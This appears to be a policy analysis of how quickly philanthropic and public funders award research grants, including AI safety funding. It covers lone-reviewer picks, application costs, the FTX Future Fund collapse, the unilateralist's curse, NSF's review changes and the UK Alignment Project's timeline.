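Many quick funders, from Fast Grants to Manifund's regrantors, deliberately rely on one or two enthusiasts instead of an average score. They reason that committees favour proposals nobody dislikes, so a lone supporter may have seen something that the average hides. For the same reason, some science funders let a reviewer use a "golden ticket" to rescue one proposal that the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done this since 2017, and NSF has proposed trials.

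Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes every reviewer's score, so Wang could identify the rejected papers with a lone supporter and check how often other researchers cited them over the next two years. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have given a mean citation ranking 7.75 percentile points higher than choosing those with one unusually keen reviewer. The papers with a lone supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random.

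This result is a reason for funders to be cautious about relying on lone supporters, but it is only indirect evidence about grants. The reviewers were judging finished papers, and they weren't spending a limited budget or risking their reputations. Wang could find citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The result also concerns average citations, while a funder such as EA Funds hopes for a few very large successes, which lone supporters might be better at spotting.

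Real discretion has a somewhat better record. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for experimental energy technology, programme directors choose projects themselves. Wang cites a study that found they tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. But ARPA-E's directors can read the reviews before overruling them, whereas a regrantor may have only the proposal and a conversation with the applicant.

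### Time spent on proposals that fail

A long process also takes up applicants' time. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils for *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*. Writing and reviewing one application cost an average of £24,445, or about 3% of the money requested. Because 23% of applications succeeded, the cost per award was more than four times as high, or about 13% of the award's value. Applicants bore 89% of the cost. These are rough estimates, since only 11% of the people surveyed replied.

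The percentage looks tolerable because the average request was about £849,000. If researchers had to write the same application for a £50,000 grant and had the same chance of success, each award would cost about £106,000 to allocate, more than twice the value of the grant. Long reviews therefore make the least sense for small grants, which most quick funders specialise in.

US figures for proposals are similar in scale. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of 195 astronomers and psychologists, found that the average federal proposal took its lead investigator 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. If the 4,000 people who applied to Fast Grants in its first week had each written a proposal like this, it would have taken about 684,000 hours, or some 340 working years, compared with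 about one working year for half-hour forms.

Some of the hours spent on a rejected proposal are useful. Myers (2022) argues in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that effort in a grant competition needn't be excessive if it goes into the public good the grant is meant to produce. Working out a research design, for example, is part of the research. Pollitt and colleagues found some support for this among their applicants. About 80% said that applying had refined their thinking, and 85% said it had helped them find collaborators. But 86% rated the burden of the main application as high or very high, and much of the work went into budgets, justifications and data plans. Writing two or three pages about the research would probably bring most of the intellectual benefit.

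*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes an Australian scheme for health services research that made this trade. The scheme limited proposals to 1,200 words, and applicants spent an average of seven days on each. Applicants to Australia's main medical research funder reported spending 34 days, but their projects were larger.

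Long forms help funders by discouraging people with weak ideas from applying. Fast Grants, which had a half-hour form, got far more applications than its organisers expected. A short form saves applicants many hours but moves some of the work to reviewers.

### Money among acquaintances

A funder can decide quickly about people it already knows, because it has seen their work and needs fewer references. A stranger with an equally good idea has to wait or gets no answer. One former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund left because of duties on the board of the charity that then hosted the fund, and later chose not to return. This person had become sceptical of a system in which money moved mostly among people who already knew each other, with little supervision. They thought the fund had recruited managers from too small a pool, and that full-time staff with more support would do better.

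The fund's closure raised the same problem. The fund sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, the platform of Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, who was also due to help allocate the money. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing chair said that Lightcone had waived its fees to avoid the perception of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved, but thought the fees were the smaller issue. In a field this small, many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. The commenter thought this was unavoidable and acceptable, as long as everybody acknowledged it.

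Personal knowledge is often useful evidence. A regrantor who has worked with somebody for two years may know more about them than three unacquainted reviewers can learn from a 15-page application. Formal competitions also have insiders. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* (2026) describes calls that look open but suit organisations that already have funding, and paperwork that burdens small applicants most.

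The harm to outsiders is hard to measure because a funder can count the strangers it rejected, but not the people who never heard of it or assumed they had no chance. It could at least compare how its grants to acquaintances and strangers turned out, but none of the quick AI safety funders seems to have published such a comparison.

Conflict-of-interest rules need not slow decisions much. The Australian scheme also worked in a small community, where reviewers often knew the applicants. Committee members had to declare any interest, including apparent conflicts, and the scheme still decided within eight weeks. When one evaluator has a conflict, a fund with several can pass the application to another. This is harder for a regrantor, who decides alone, which is one reason to publish who made each grant and how they knew the recipient.

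### The reports that stopped

The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish detailed reports on its grants, including the managers' reasons for making them. Asya Bergal, then its chair, stopped requiring these reports as applications multiplied, and the fund listed its grants in a public database instead. Bergal also let some recipients keep their grants out of the public record.

Bergal's defence was that the fund could help the field by making good grants or by sharing its reasoning, and that making good grants mattered more for this fund. Private grants also attracted good applicants the fund would otherwise have missed. Bergal had hoped managers would publish reports on their own initiative, but later thought it should have been obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement.

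If a short write-up took half an hour, the 263 grants that the fund made in the year to March 2023 would have needed about 130 hours. That is roughly 4% of the managers' time, or enough to evaluate about 37 more applications, about two weeks' worth in early 2023. Full reports of the old kind would have taken several times as long.

Several people told Bergal they were disappointed. Readers lost a chance to learn how experienced grantmakers think, and donors lost the best way to judge whether the fund was spending their money well. The managers also discussed grants with one another less and mostly worked alone. Without the reports, the worry about social circles is harder to settle, because nobody outside the fund can check whether a private grant went to a friend of the manager who approved it.

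The fund published some reports again in 2023, when it was raising money from the public. A short note on every grant above a certain size, written while the manager has the reasons in mind, would preserve most of the benefit of these reports. The fund could publish the note after the decision, so the applicant wouldn't have to wait for it.

### The FTX Future Fund

The end of the FTX Future Fund was the most dramatic failure of a fast funder in this field, but speed was not its main cause. The fund launched in February 2022. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, according to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. Applicants to its first open call had until 21 March, and the fund told them that it tried to avoid reviews that dragged on for months.

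Staff later said they had decided on the vast majority of proposals roughly on schedule, while complicated or expensive ones took longer. At one point, probably about two months after the deadline, they reported that about 99% of applicants had a decision and the others had been told when to expect news. But one applicant whose answer was due by 20 April was still waiting after sending a reminder.

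The FTX Future Fund also relied on regranting. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers, most of whom had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. Manifund later started its regrantors with much smaller budgets. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, a team member admitted to "under-communicating". At launch, the fund had stressed ambition and fast decisions before explaining how it made those decisions, and some people in the field had become worried.

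The whole FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, saying the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some researchers at leading universities never received their money, and others were trying to return grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

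US bankruptcy law lets the people who wind up a company try to recover some of the payments it made in the previous two years. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so in principle all its grants could be open to such claims. Recipients who had already spent the money on salaries were in the worst position, since they had nothing left to return.

A fund that took six months over each decision would still have lost the same donor on the same day. It would have paid out less by then, so fewer people would have had to worry about returning money, but more would have been waiting for grants that never came. A longer review would not have exposed the fraud, because reviewers examine applicants, and finding the fraud required checking the donor.

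Speed widened the damage, because the fund made so many commitments in a few months that many people had left jobs or planned projects around money from one source. But the size of the commitments and the dependence on a single donor contributed more to the damage than how quickly the fund made each decision. A fund could decide quickly and still protect its grantees if it promised only money it already held and raised that money from several donors. Public agencies don't depend on one person's fortune, but their yearly budgets carry other risks, as applicants to NSF learned in 2026.

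### A grant that others would refuse

Some projects meant to make AI safer could do harm. A team might publish a reliable way to defeat the safeguards on a widely used model, or a clumsy campaign might turn politicians against a good law. If many people can each fund a project alone, a harmful one can get funded even if only one of them misjudges it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

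Suppose that 40 people can each approve grants, about as many as the Survival and Flourishing Fund has Speculators. A harmful project applies to all of them, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

Requiring two grantors to agree would cut this to 6%. It would also make it harder for good but unusual projects to get funding, such as one with a 5% chance of persuading each grantor.

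| Chance that the project gets funded | One person can approve | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful project, each grantor has a 1% chance of approving | 33% | 6% |
| Good but unusual project, each grantor has a 5% chance of approving | 87% | 60% |

Real grantors talk to each other and share many opinions, so their mistakes overlap and the figures for a single approver are probably too high. The direction of the effect is still right, for good projects as well as harmful ones.

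Rewarding grantors for good judgement can encourage them to fund harmful projects. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced Speculation Grants on a discussion forum, a commenter described a project that would do more harm than good on average but had a 10% chance of looking far better than every other quick grant in the round. The fund later evaluates the grants and tops up the budgets of grantors whose choices look good. Suppose a grantor gives the project $50,000 and would gain $800,000 in new budget if it succeeded. The expected gain is $80,000, which is more than the grant. If the project fails, the grantor loses only the $50,000, however much damage the project does, unless the evaluators can give it a value below zero. The commenter added that the grantor has even more to gain if everyone else refuses to fund the project, because the reward isn't shared.

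This incentive would matter most to grantors who cared only about the size of their budgets. The fund's Speculators are volunteers who presumably care about the outcome, and they tell each other about their grants, which gives others a chance to object. Telling people after a decision is weak protection, though, because the money may be paid out within weeks. It would be better to announce a risky grant two days before approving it and let any colleague who objects send it to the slower review.

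Most quick grants don't need a second opinion. A student who gets $500 of computing credits to repeat a published experiment is unlikely to cause a disaster. Funders could let one person approve such work quickly and ask for a second opinion on projects that involve dangerous biology, attacks on deployed systems or political campaigns. Delaying those few projects by two days would slow grantmaking far less than sending every application to a committee.

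### What taxpayers' money requires

Public agencies that hurry give up different things than philanthropic funders do, because they owe duties to people who will never get a grant. They are expected to give everyone eligible the same chance to apply, explain their decisions, and keep records that auditors can check. Some of these duties take longer than others.

Giving all applicants equal access usually adds the most delay. An agency has to publish its call and leave it open long enough for people without inside knowledge to find it and write a proposal. NSF's standard timetable allows 90 days for this. Shorter proposals need less time, and the Australian scheme kept each round open for only four weeks because applicants had to write just 1,200 words. Equal treatment also requires reviewers without conflicts of interest, who can be hard to find in a small field.

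Funders mostly explain decisions after making them. The Australian scheme, whose partners included the state health department and a public hospital, sent unsuccessful applicants written comments within three weeks of the decision. By 2013 about a third of its eligible proposals were resubmissions, and reviewers checked whether the applicants had acted on the earlier advice. Applicants who know why they failed can waste less time on a second attempt.

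Auditors do most of their work after the money has gone out. But the grants office's check before an award delays applicants, especially new organisations, which have no earlier audits to show.

Between 2012 and 2013 the Australian scheme considered 228 eligible proposals and funded 21, with up to A$80,000 each. Every applicant had an answer within eight weeks of the deadline. Two reviewers read each proposal independently, spending an average of 36 minutes on it, before the committee met to discuss the promising ones and interview the finalists. Each round had 31 to 89 eligible proposals, so it is unclear whether the same staff could have handled thousands.

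The organisers also had to be less open with applicants. In one round they recorded the committee's discussions and sent edited transcripts to the applicants they had interviewed, who found them very helpful. In the next round they still recorded the discussions but only had time to send written summaries.

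## Can public agencies award money faster and stay accountable?

Public agencies could decide much faster than they usually do, and most of the necessary changes don't require a new law. NSF staff can already approve some grants without outside review, but these made up only about 3.5% of the agency's awards in fiscal 2021. For alignment research, the best test so far is Britain's Alignment Project. AISI planned to choose the winners within ten weeks of the deadline and announced them after 23 weeks.

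### Grants that skip outside review

NSF has two kinds of quick grant. RAPID pays for research that can't wait because the data, facilities or equipment may soon be unavailable, for example after an earthquake. EAGER pays for early work on untested ideas that could change a field. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit for a one-year RAPID grant from $200,000 to $300,000, and for a two-year EAGER grant from $300,000 to $400,000.

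In fiscal 2021, NSF funded 118 of 137 RAPID proposals (86%) and 283 of 375 EAGER proposals (75%), compared with 26% of all proposals, according to Rissi (2023), in *Merit Review Process*. The rates for RAPID and EAGER are probably higher because applicants ask a program officer first and give up if the answer is discouraging. This saves everybody work, but it favours researchers who already know a program officer.

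Even if all 401 of these grants had reached the old limits, they would have cost about $108 million, or 1.3% of the $8.3 billion that NSF committed that year. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says applicants can hear back in "a matter of weeks", but NSF's figures on speed combine quick grants with the rest, so it is unclear how quickly applicants hear. The grants office then normally takes about 30 days to process an approved grant, so somebody with 30 days of early access to a new AI model would probably get the money too late.

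NSF keeps RAPID grants rare largely by choice. In 2020 it invited RAPID proposals on COVID-19 and made 869 awards, up from 142 the year before. Its computer science directorate made four RAPID awards in 2019, 157 in 2020 and three in 2021. A similar invitation for urgent tests of AI systems would fit the existing rules, though the money would probably come out of the budget for ordinary grants.

### Agreements outside the usual rules

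NIH has no permanent equivalent of RAPID. During the pandemic it set up RADx, a temporary programme to develop COVID-19 tests. RADx started with about $1.5 billion and had its own review committees. It used agreements called other transactions, which are legally neither grants nor ordinary contracts, so staff could negotiate terms without following many of the usual procurement rules.

Since 2020, every NIH institute has been able to use other transactions with the NIH director's approval, but FAS found that many had never done so. FAS also found that nobody had assessed RADx's overall impact and efficiency, and it asked Congress to order a review. RADx is good evidence that NIH can move quickly, but without such a review it is hard to know what NIH gives up by doing so. NIH also let scientists redirect existing grants to study the virus, which looked easier but reportedly took several months.

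FAS thought NIH could also speed up the R21, an ordinary small grant for exploratory research. It takes at least nine months because the review panels and advisory councils meet only three times a year. FAS estimated that short monthly meetings online would cut this to two or three months. Reviewers would spend no less time on each proposal, because the time would be saved between meetings. FAS also suggested that each institute put at least 1% of its budget into faster programmes. For the National Institute on Aging, that would have been $40 million in 2022, not far short of the roughly $50 million that Fast Grants raised in 2020.

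### NSF's lighter review

In December 2025 NSF changed its review process for nearly all proposals. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff, gives the reasons. A 43-day shutdown had left a backlog of unreviewed proposals and cancelled panels, the agency had lost many staff, and it had to commit most of its 2026 budget by the end of September. The main changes were:

| | Before | From December 2025 |
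|---|---|---|
| Reviews required for a full proposal | Three | Two |
| Reviews by NSF's own staff | Only for some types, such as RAPID | Can replace one of the two |
| Awards without a panel discussion | Not allowed for proposals sent to a panel | Allowed if the written reviews are strong enough |
| Panel members asking to discuss a proposal that staff had set aside | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Panel summary | No standard length | Usually three to five sentences |

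Program officers can still ask for more reviews. In the memo, NSF describes a staff review as a fallback for rare cases when a program officer can't get two outside reviews. The public notice issued a week later allows staff reviews but leaves out that condition.

The reliability figures from Norwegian funders allow a rough estimate of how much project quality would fall if NSF used two outside reviews per proposal instead of four, its average in 2021. The top-rated fifth of proposals would be about 1.03 standard deviations better than average with four reviews and about 0.86 with two. If one standard deviation is worth as much as the average project, the projects chosen with two reviews would be worth about 8% less. Using two reviews would still be worthwhile if it saved more than a month and a half on research that loses half its value in a year, or more than seven months on research that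 takes five years to lose half its value.

There is no sign yet that NSF's new rules have saved time. NSF hasn't published its average time to decision for fiscal 2026. In July 2026, an official at an unnamed university told the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, that the university's pending NSF proposals had been waiting 207 days on average, and that the ones chosen for awards had taken 395 days (Agarwal, 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*). This is one university's case, reported by a group that lobbies for more research funding, and some of the wait predates the new rules. But other universities reported that proposals with high scores had received no award. Shorter reviews can't fix that, because NSF was short of staff and held back more than $1 billion that year.

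In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer told the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, that NSF wanted 75% of applicants to have a decision within six months (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). By then, NSF's official performance goal had changed to an average decision time. NSF met the 75% mark in four of the ten years to 2021, most recently in 2016. It would now have to do so with 65% of the staff it had in February 2025. If the number of proposals stays the same, each remaining employee has about 54% more of them to handle.

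### Thinner records and political influence

Critics fear that the new rules will make NSF worse at picking the best proposals, McKenzie (2026) reports in *FYI science policy briefs*. Monmouth University's grants office warned researchers that an internal reviewer gives more weight to NSF's own priorities (*The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)*). One program officer told *Science* that the changes were "like a stick in the spokes of merit review", according to *NSF Cuts Grant Solicitations in Half and Overhauls Peer Review*, an article by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software.

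NSF argues that a long panel summary mostly repeats the individual reviews, which already cover each criterion. That defence is reasonable but incomplete. Program officers also already had a lot of discretion. In 2021, NSF turned down nearly 1,500 proposals that reviewers had rated at least as highly as the average winner, so someone had to choose among them on grounds other than reviewers' scores.

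Written reasons matter more when program officers have more discretion, but NSF has cut both these and the number of reviews. An applicant or auditor with only two reviews and a five-sentence summary can hardly tell whether a proposal lost on its merits or because it didn't fit the administration's priorities. The memo drops outside review for conferences and workshops costing up to $200,000, but keeps a final sign-off by NSF's chief science officer to comply with President Trump's executive order on the oversight of federal grants. NSF could restore much of the lost accountability by having program officers publish a paragraph on why they passed over higher-rated proposals. This would take minutes per decision and wouldn't delay awards, because they could write it afterward.

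The National Science Board's report, *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape*, came out at about the same time. A commission started work on it in February 2023 and planned to finish by spring 2024. The board concluded that expert review in open competition is still the best way to award money, and that program directors should have as much power as possible over individual decisions and the overall mix of projects. The board's *Policy Recommendations* also call for more transparency and for reviewers from a wider range of employers and regions. According to NSF (2025), the board wants the agency to build its mix of awards centrally so that it can match national priorities more nimbly.

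Those aims conflict. A program director with real power might fund a proposal outside the current priorities, but an agency that plans its awards centrally might block it. The board has also heard complaints about NSF's plan for fewer and broader calls. One member feared that this would hurt junior academics, but NSF said their success rates shouldn't fall.

### The Alignment Project from launch to awards

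The Alignment Project did not have NSF's backlog, and its organisers aimed to move quickly. The planned dates in this table come from the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

| Step | Date | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 July 2025 | 42 days before |
| Deadline for first applications | 10 September 2025 | 0 |
| Shortlist (planned) | 17 September 2025 | 7 |
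| Full applications due (planned) | 15 October 2025 | 35 |
| Decisions (planned) | 5–19 November 2025 | 56–70 |
| Awards announced | 20 February 2026 | 163 |

AISI announced the winners 163 days after the application deadline and three months after the last planned decision date. It may have told them privately before then, so the decisions took at most 163 days. NSF took a similar time in 2023, announcing the first awards of its AI safety programme 158 days after the deadline. The British programme was quicker overall, at 205 days from launch to announcement compared with NSF's 246, but only because it gave applicants 42 days to apply instead of 88.

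AISI's plan may have failed at its first step, because it allowed a week to assess the first applications and received more than 800. Each could include 1,200 words on the problem, the timetable and the budget, or up to a million words in total. The two-stage design was still good for applicants. Seven in eight got an answer without writing a full proposal, and about 60% of those who wrote one got a grant.

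While applicants waited, the project's funding grew from just over £15 million at launch to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. The 60 grants average about £450,000, so the £12 million added after the launch would pay for about 27 of them.

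If the awards were late because AISI was waiting for that money, the wait was probably worth it. A three-month delay cuts about 16% from the value of research that goes out of date in a year or so, while the new money increased the number of projects by about 80%. But AISI could have announced the 33 or so best projects in November, when it already had the money for them, and the others in February.

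The partnership raises a separate accountability question, because AI companies are helping to pay for research that might show their products to be unsafe. The guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes an arrangement in which the company had no influence over selection and paid for additional projects that had already passed expert review. That model is better, and it adds no delay because the company can join at the end.

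Winners then had to wait for payment. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If the winners signed their agreements and started work as quickly as the guidance asked, the first payments would have come around late April 2026, almost nine months after the launch. A university can easily cover a month or two of salaries, but a new nonprofit might have to borrow or ask a private funder for money.

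People who missed the deadline wait longest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in February 2026 that the next round would open that summer. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes. Someone with an idea on 11 September 2025 would therefore have had to wait at least 16 months just to apply, and faster reviewing would not shorten that wait.

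AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, avoided this problem for a while. It offered up to £200,000 per project and assessed each application as it came in. AISI aimed to respond to an initial application within two to four weeks, work with the applicant on a full proposal for about two weeks, and decide within another four weeks. That would take eight to ten weeks in all, close to the Alignment Project's target but without the wait for a deadline. AISI doesn't seem to have published how long applicants actually waited.

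### What would speed up awards

Agencies control most of what makes them slow. NSF's three-review rule was in its own manual, and the new rule came a week after the memo announcing the change. The table lists the main ways to save time and who can make each change.

| Change | Main cost | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Short first application | A rougher first cut, and a few extra weeks for winners | The agency |
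| Applications at any time | Harder to compare proposals with one another | The agency |
| Small budgets that one official can award | More individual mistakes and more favours to insiders | The agency, within its own limits |
| Standard agreements, with some money in advance | Money lost when a project fails early | Mostly the agency; other transactions need authority from Congress |
| Lighter checks now and an evaluation later | Mistakes come to light after the money has gone | The agency |
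| More staff | Salaries | Congress and the administration |

Taking applications at any time would probably save the most time. For a programme with one deadline a year, it cuts the average time from idea to decision by six months without changing the review. NSF has been dropping deadlines for years, and the National Science Board credits the spread of programmes without them with a substantial part of the fall in proposals after 2018. According to Rissi's figures, proposals fell most between 2018 and 2019 in biology (35%) and engineering (31%), while awards in engineering hardly changed. Researchers apparently wrote fewer hurried proposals when they had no deadline to meet.

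The gain in engineering was partly temporary, since proposal numbers had regained more than half of their decline by 2021. NSF's decisions didn't get visibly faster either. The share of proposals decided within six months fell from 72% to 61% in 2019, though the long government shutdown that winter probably explains much of the drop. The board also wanted to know whether the researchers who stopped applying came disproportionately from particular groups or regions, which NSF hadn't studied. According to Granted AI, NSF's main research programmes now accept proposals at any time under calls issued in August 2026. This should help applicants even if reviews take as long as before.

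A short first application mainly helps the people who will be rejected. NSF already uses one for small businesses, which send a pitch that a single staff member reads before inviting a full proposal. Agencies do depend on legislators for legal authority, though, and NSF stopped accepting new pitches when Congress let the programme's authority lapse.

Standard agreements would shorten the last stage, between the decision and the payment. NSF's memo discourages program officers from negotiating with winners over anything not needed for the funding decision or for compliance with the rules. Some officers had been asking all winners to respond to reviewers' comments or cut their budgets. Ending this practice costs very little. Paying small nonprofits the first three months of a grant in advance would cost more, because some of that money would be lost, but the agency could limit the risk by doing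 it only for grants below a certain size.

Agencies don't always evaluate their grants afterwards. UKRI commissioned an outside assessment of its COVID-19 funding, but RADx had no overall assessment when FAS made its proposals. An agency that relaxes its checks before an award could set aside at the start 1% of the money for evaluation, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on finding funds later.

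Staff numbers limit all of this. Program officers have to find reviewers, read short applications and manage small budgets, so an agency that loses a third of its staff gets slower even if it drops half its rules. NSF has said it wants to resume hiring. It also has trouble finding reviewers in small or fast-moving fields, a description that fits AI safety, and plans to address this first by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. Looser rules could help because most experts in such a field know one another, but they would also weaken a safeguard against favouring friends.

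Some changes could slow awards down. NSF's draft revision of its main guide for applicants would abolish a type of renewal based on what a project has already achieved, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures* (2026). Laboratories that use these renewals would have to go through the standard process instead. Evidence from NIH suggests that late renewals are among the most damaging delays.

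### Private money during the wait

If agencies stay slow, private funders could pay researchers until the public money comes. A partial precedent is the Fast Grant that helped John Bell's group in Ottawa win public money for its COVID-19 vaccine. The private funder took the risk on an unproven idea, and the agency paid for the expensive part once there was something to review.

Universities have long done something similar with bridge funds, which keep a laboratory going while it waits for a federal grant. Agarwal reports that these funds are running out at many leading US universities, and that some universities have cut staff or admitted fewer graduate students. Bridging works when the gap is short and the grant is likely to arrive. One researcher heard from NSF that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but neither grant came, and the researcher had to let a senior postdoc and a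 full-time staff member go.

If a private funder had given each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams a £50,000 bridging grant to start work in November, it would have spent about £5 million, including £2 million on teams that AISI then rejected. The same £5 million would have paid for 11 more full grants of average size. That would have been a better use of the money than bridging most of the shortlist, because university groups could wait. Bridging makes more sense for the few teams that would otherwise have broken up, or whose results would have been out of date by spring.

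AISI is well placed to identify those teams because it has already read their budgets. It could ask shortlisted applicants whether a three-month delay would end the project and, with their permission, pass their names to funders that decide within a week or two, such as Manifund's regrantors. Most regrantors' budgets are too small for several £50,000 grants, but Coefficient Giving could easily cover them all. It doesn't have enough staff to assess applications, but AISI's reviewers would already have done most of the assessment.
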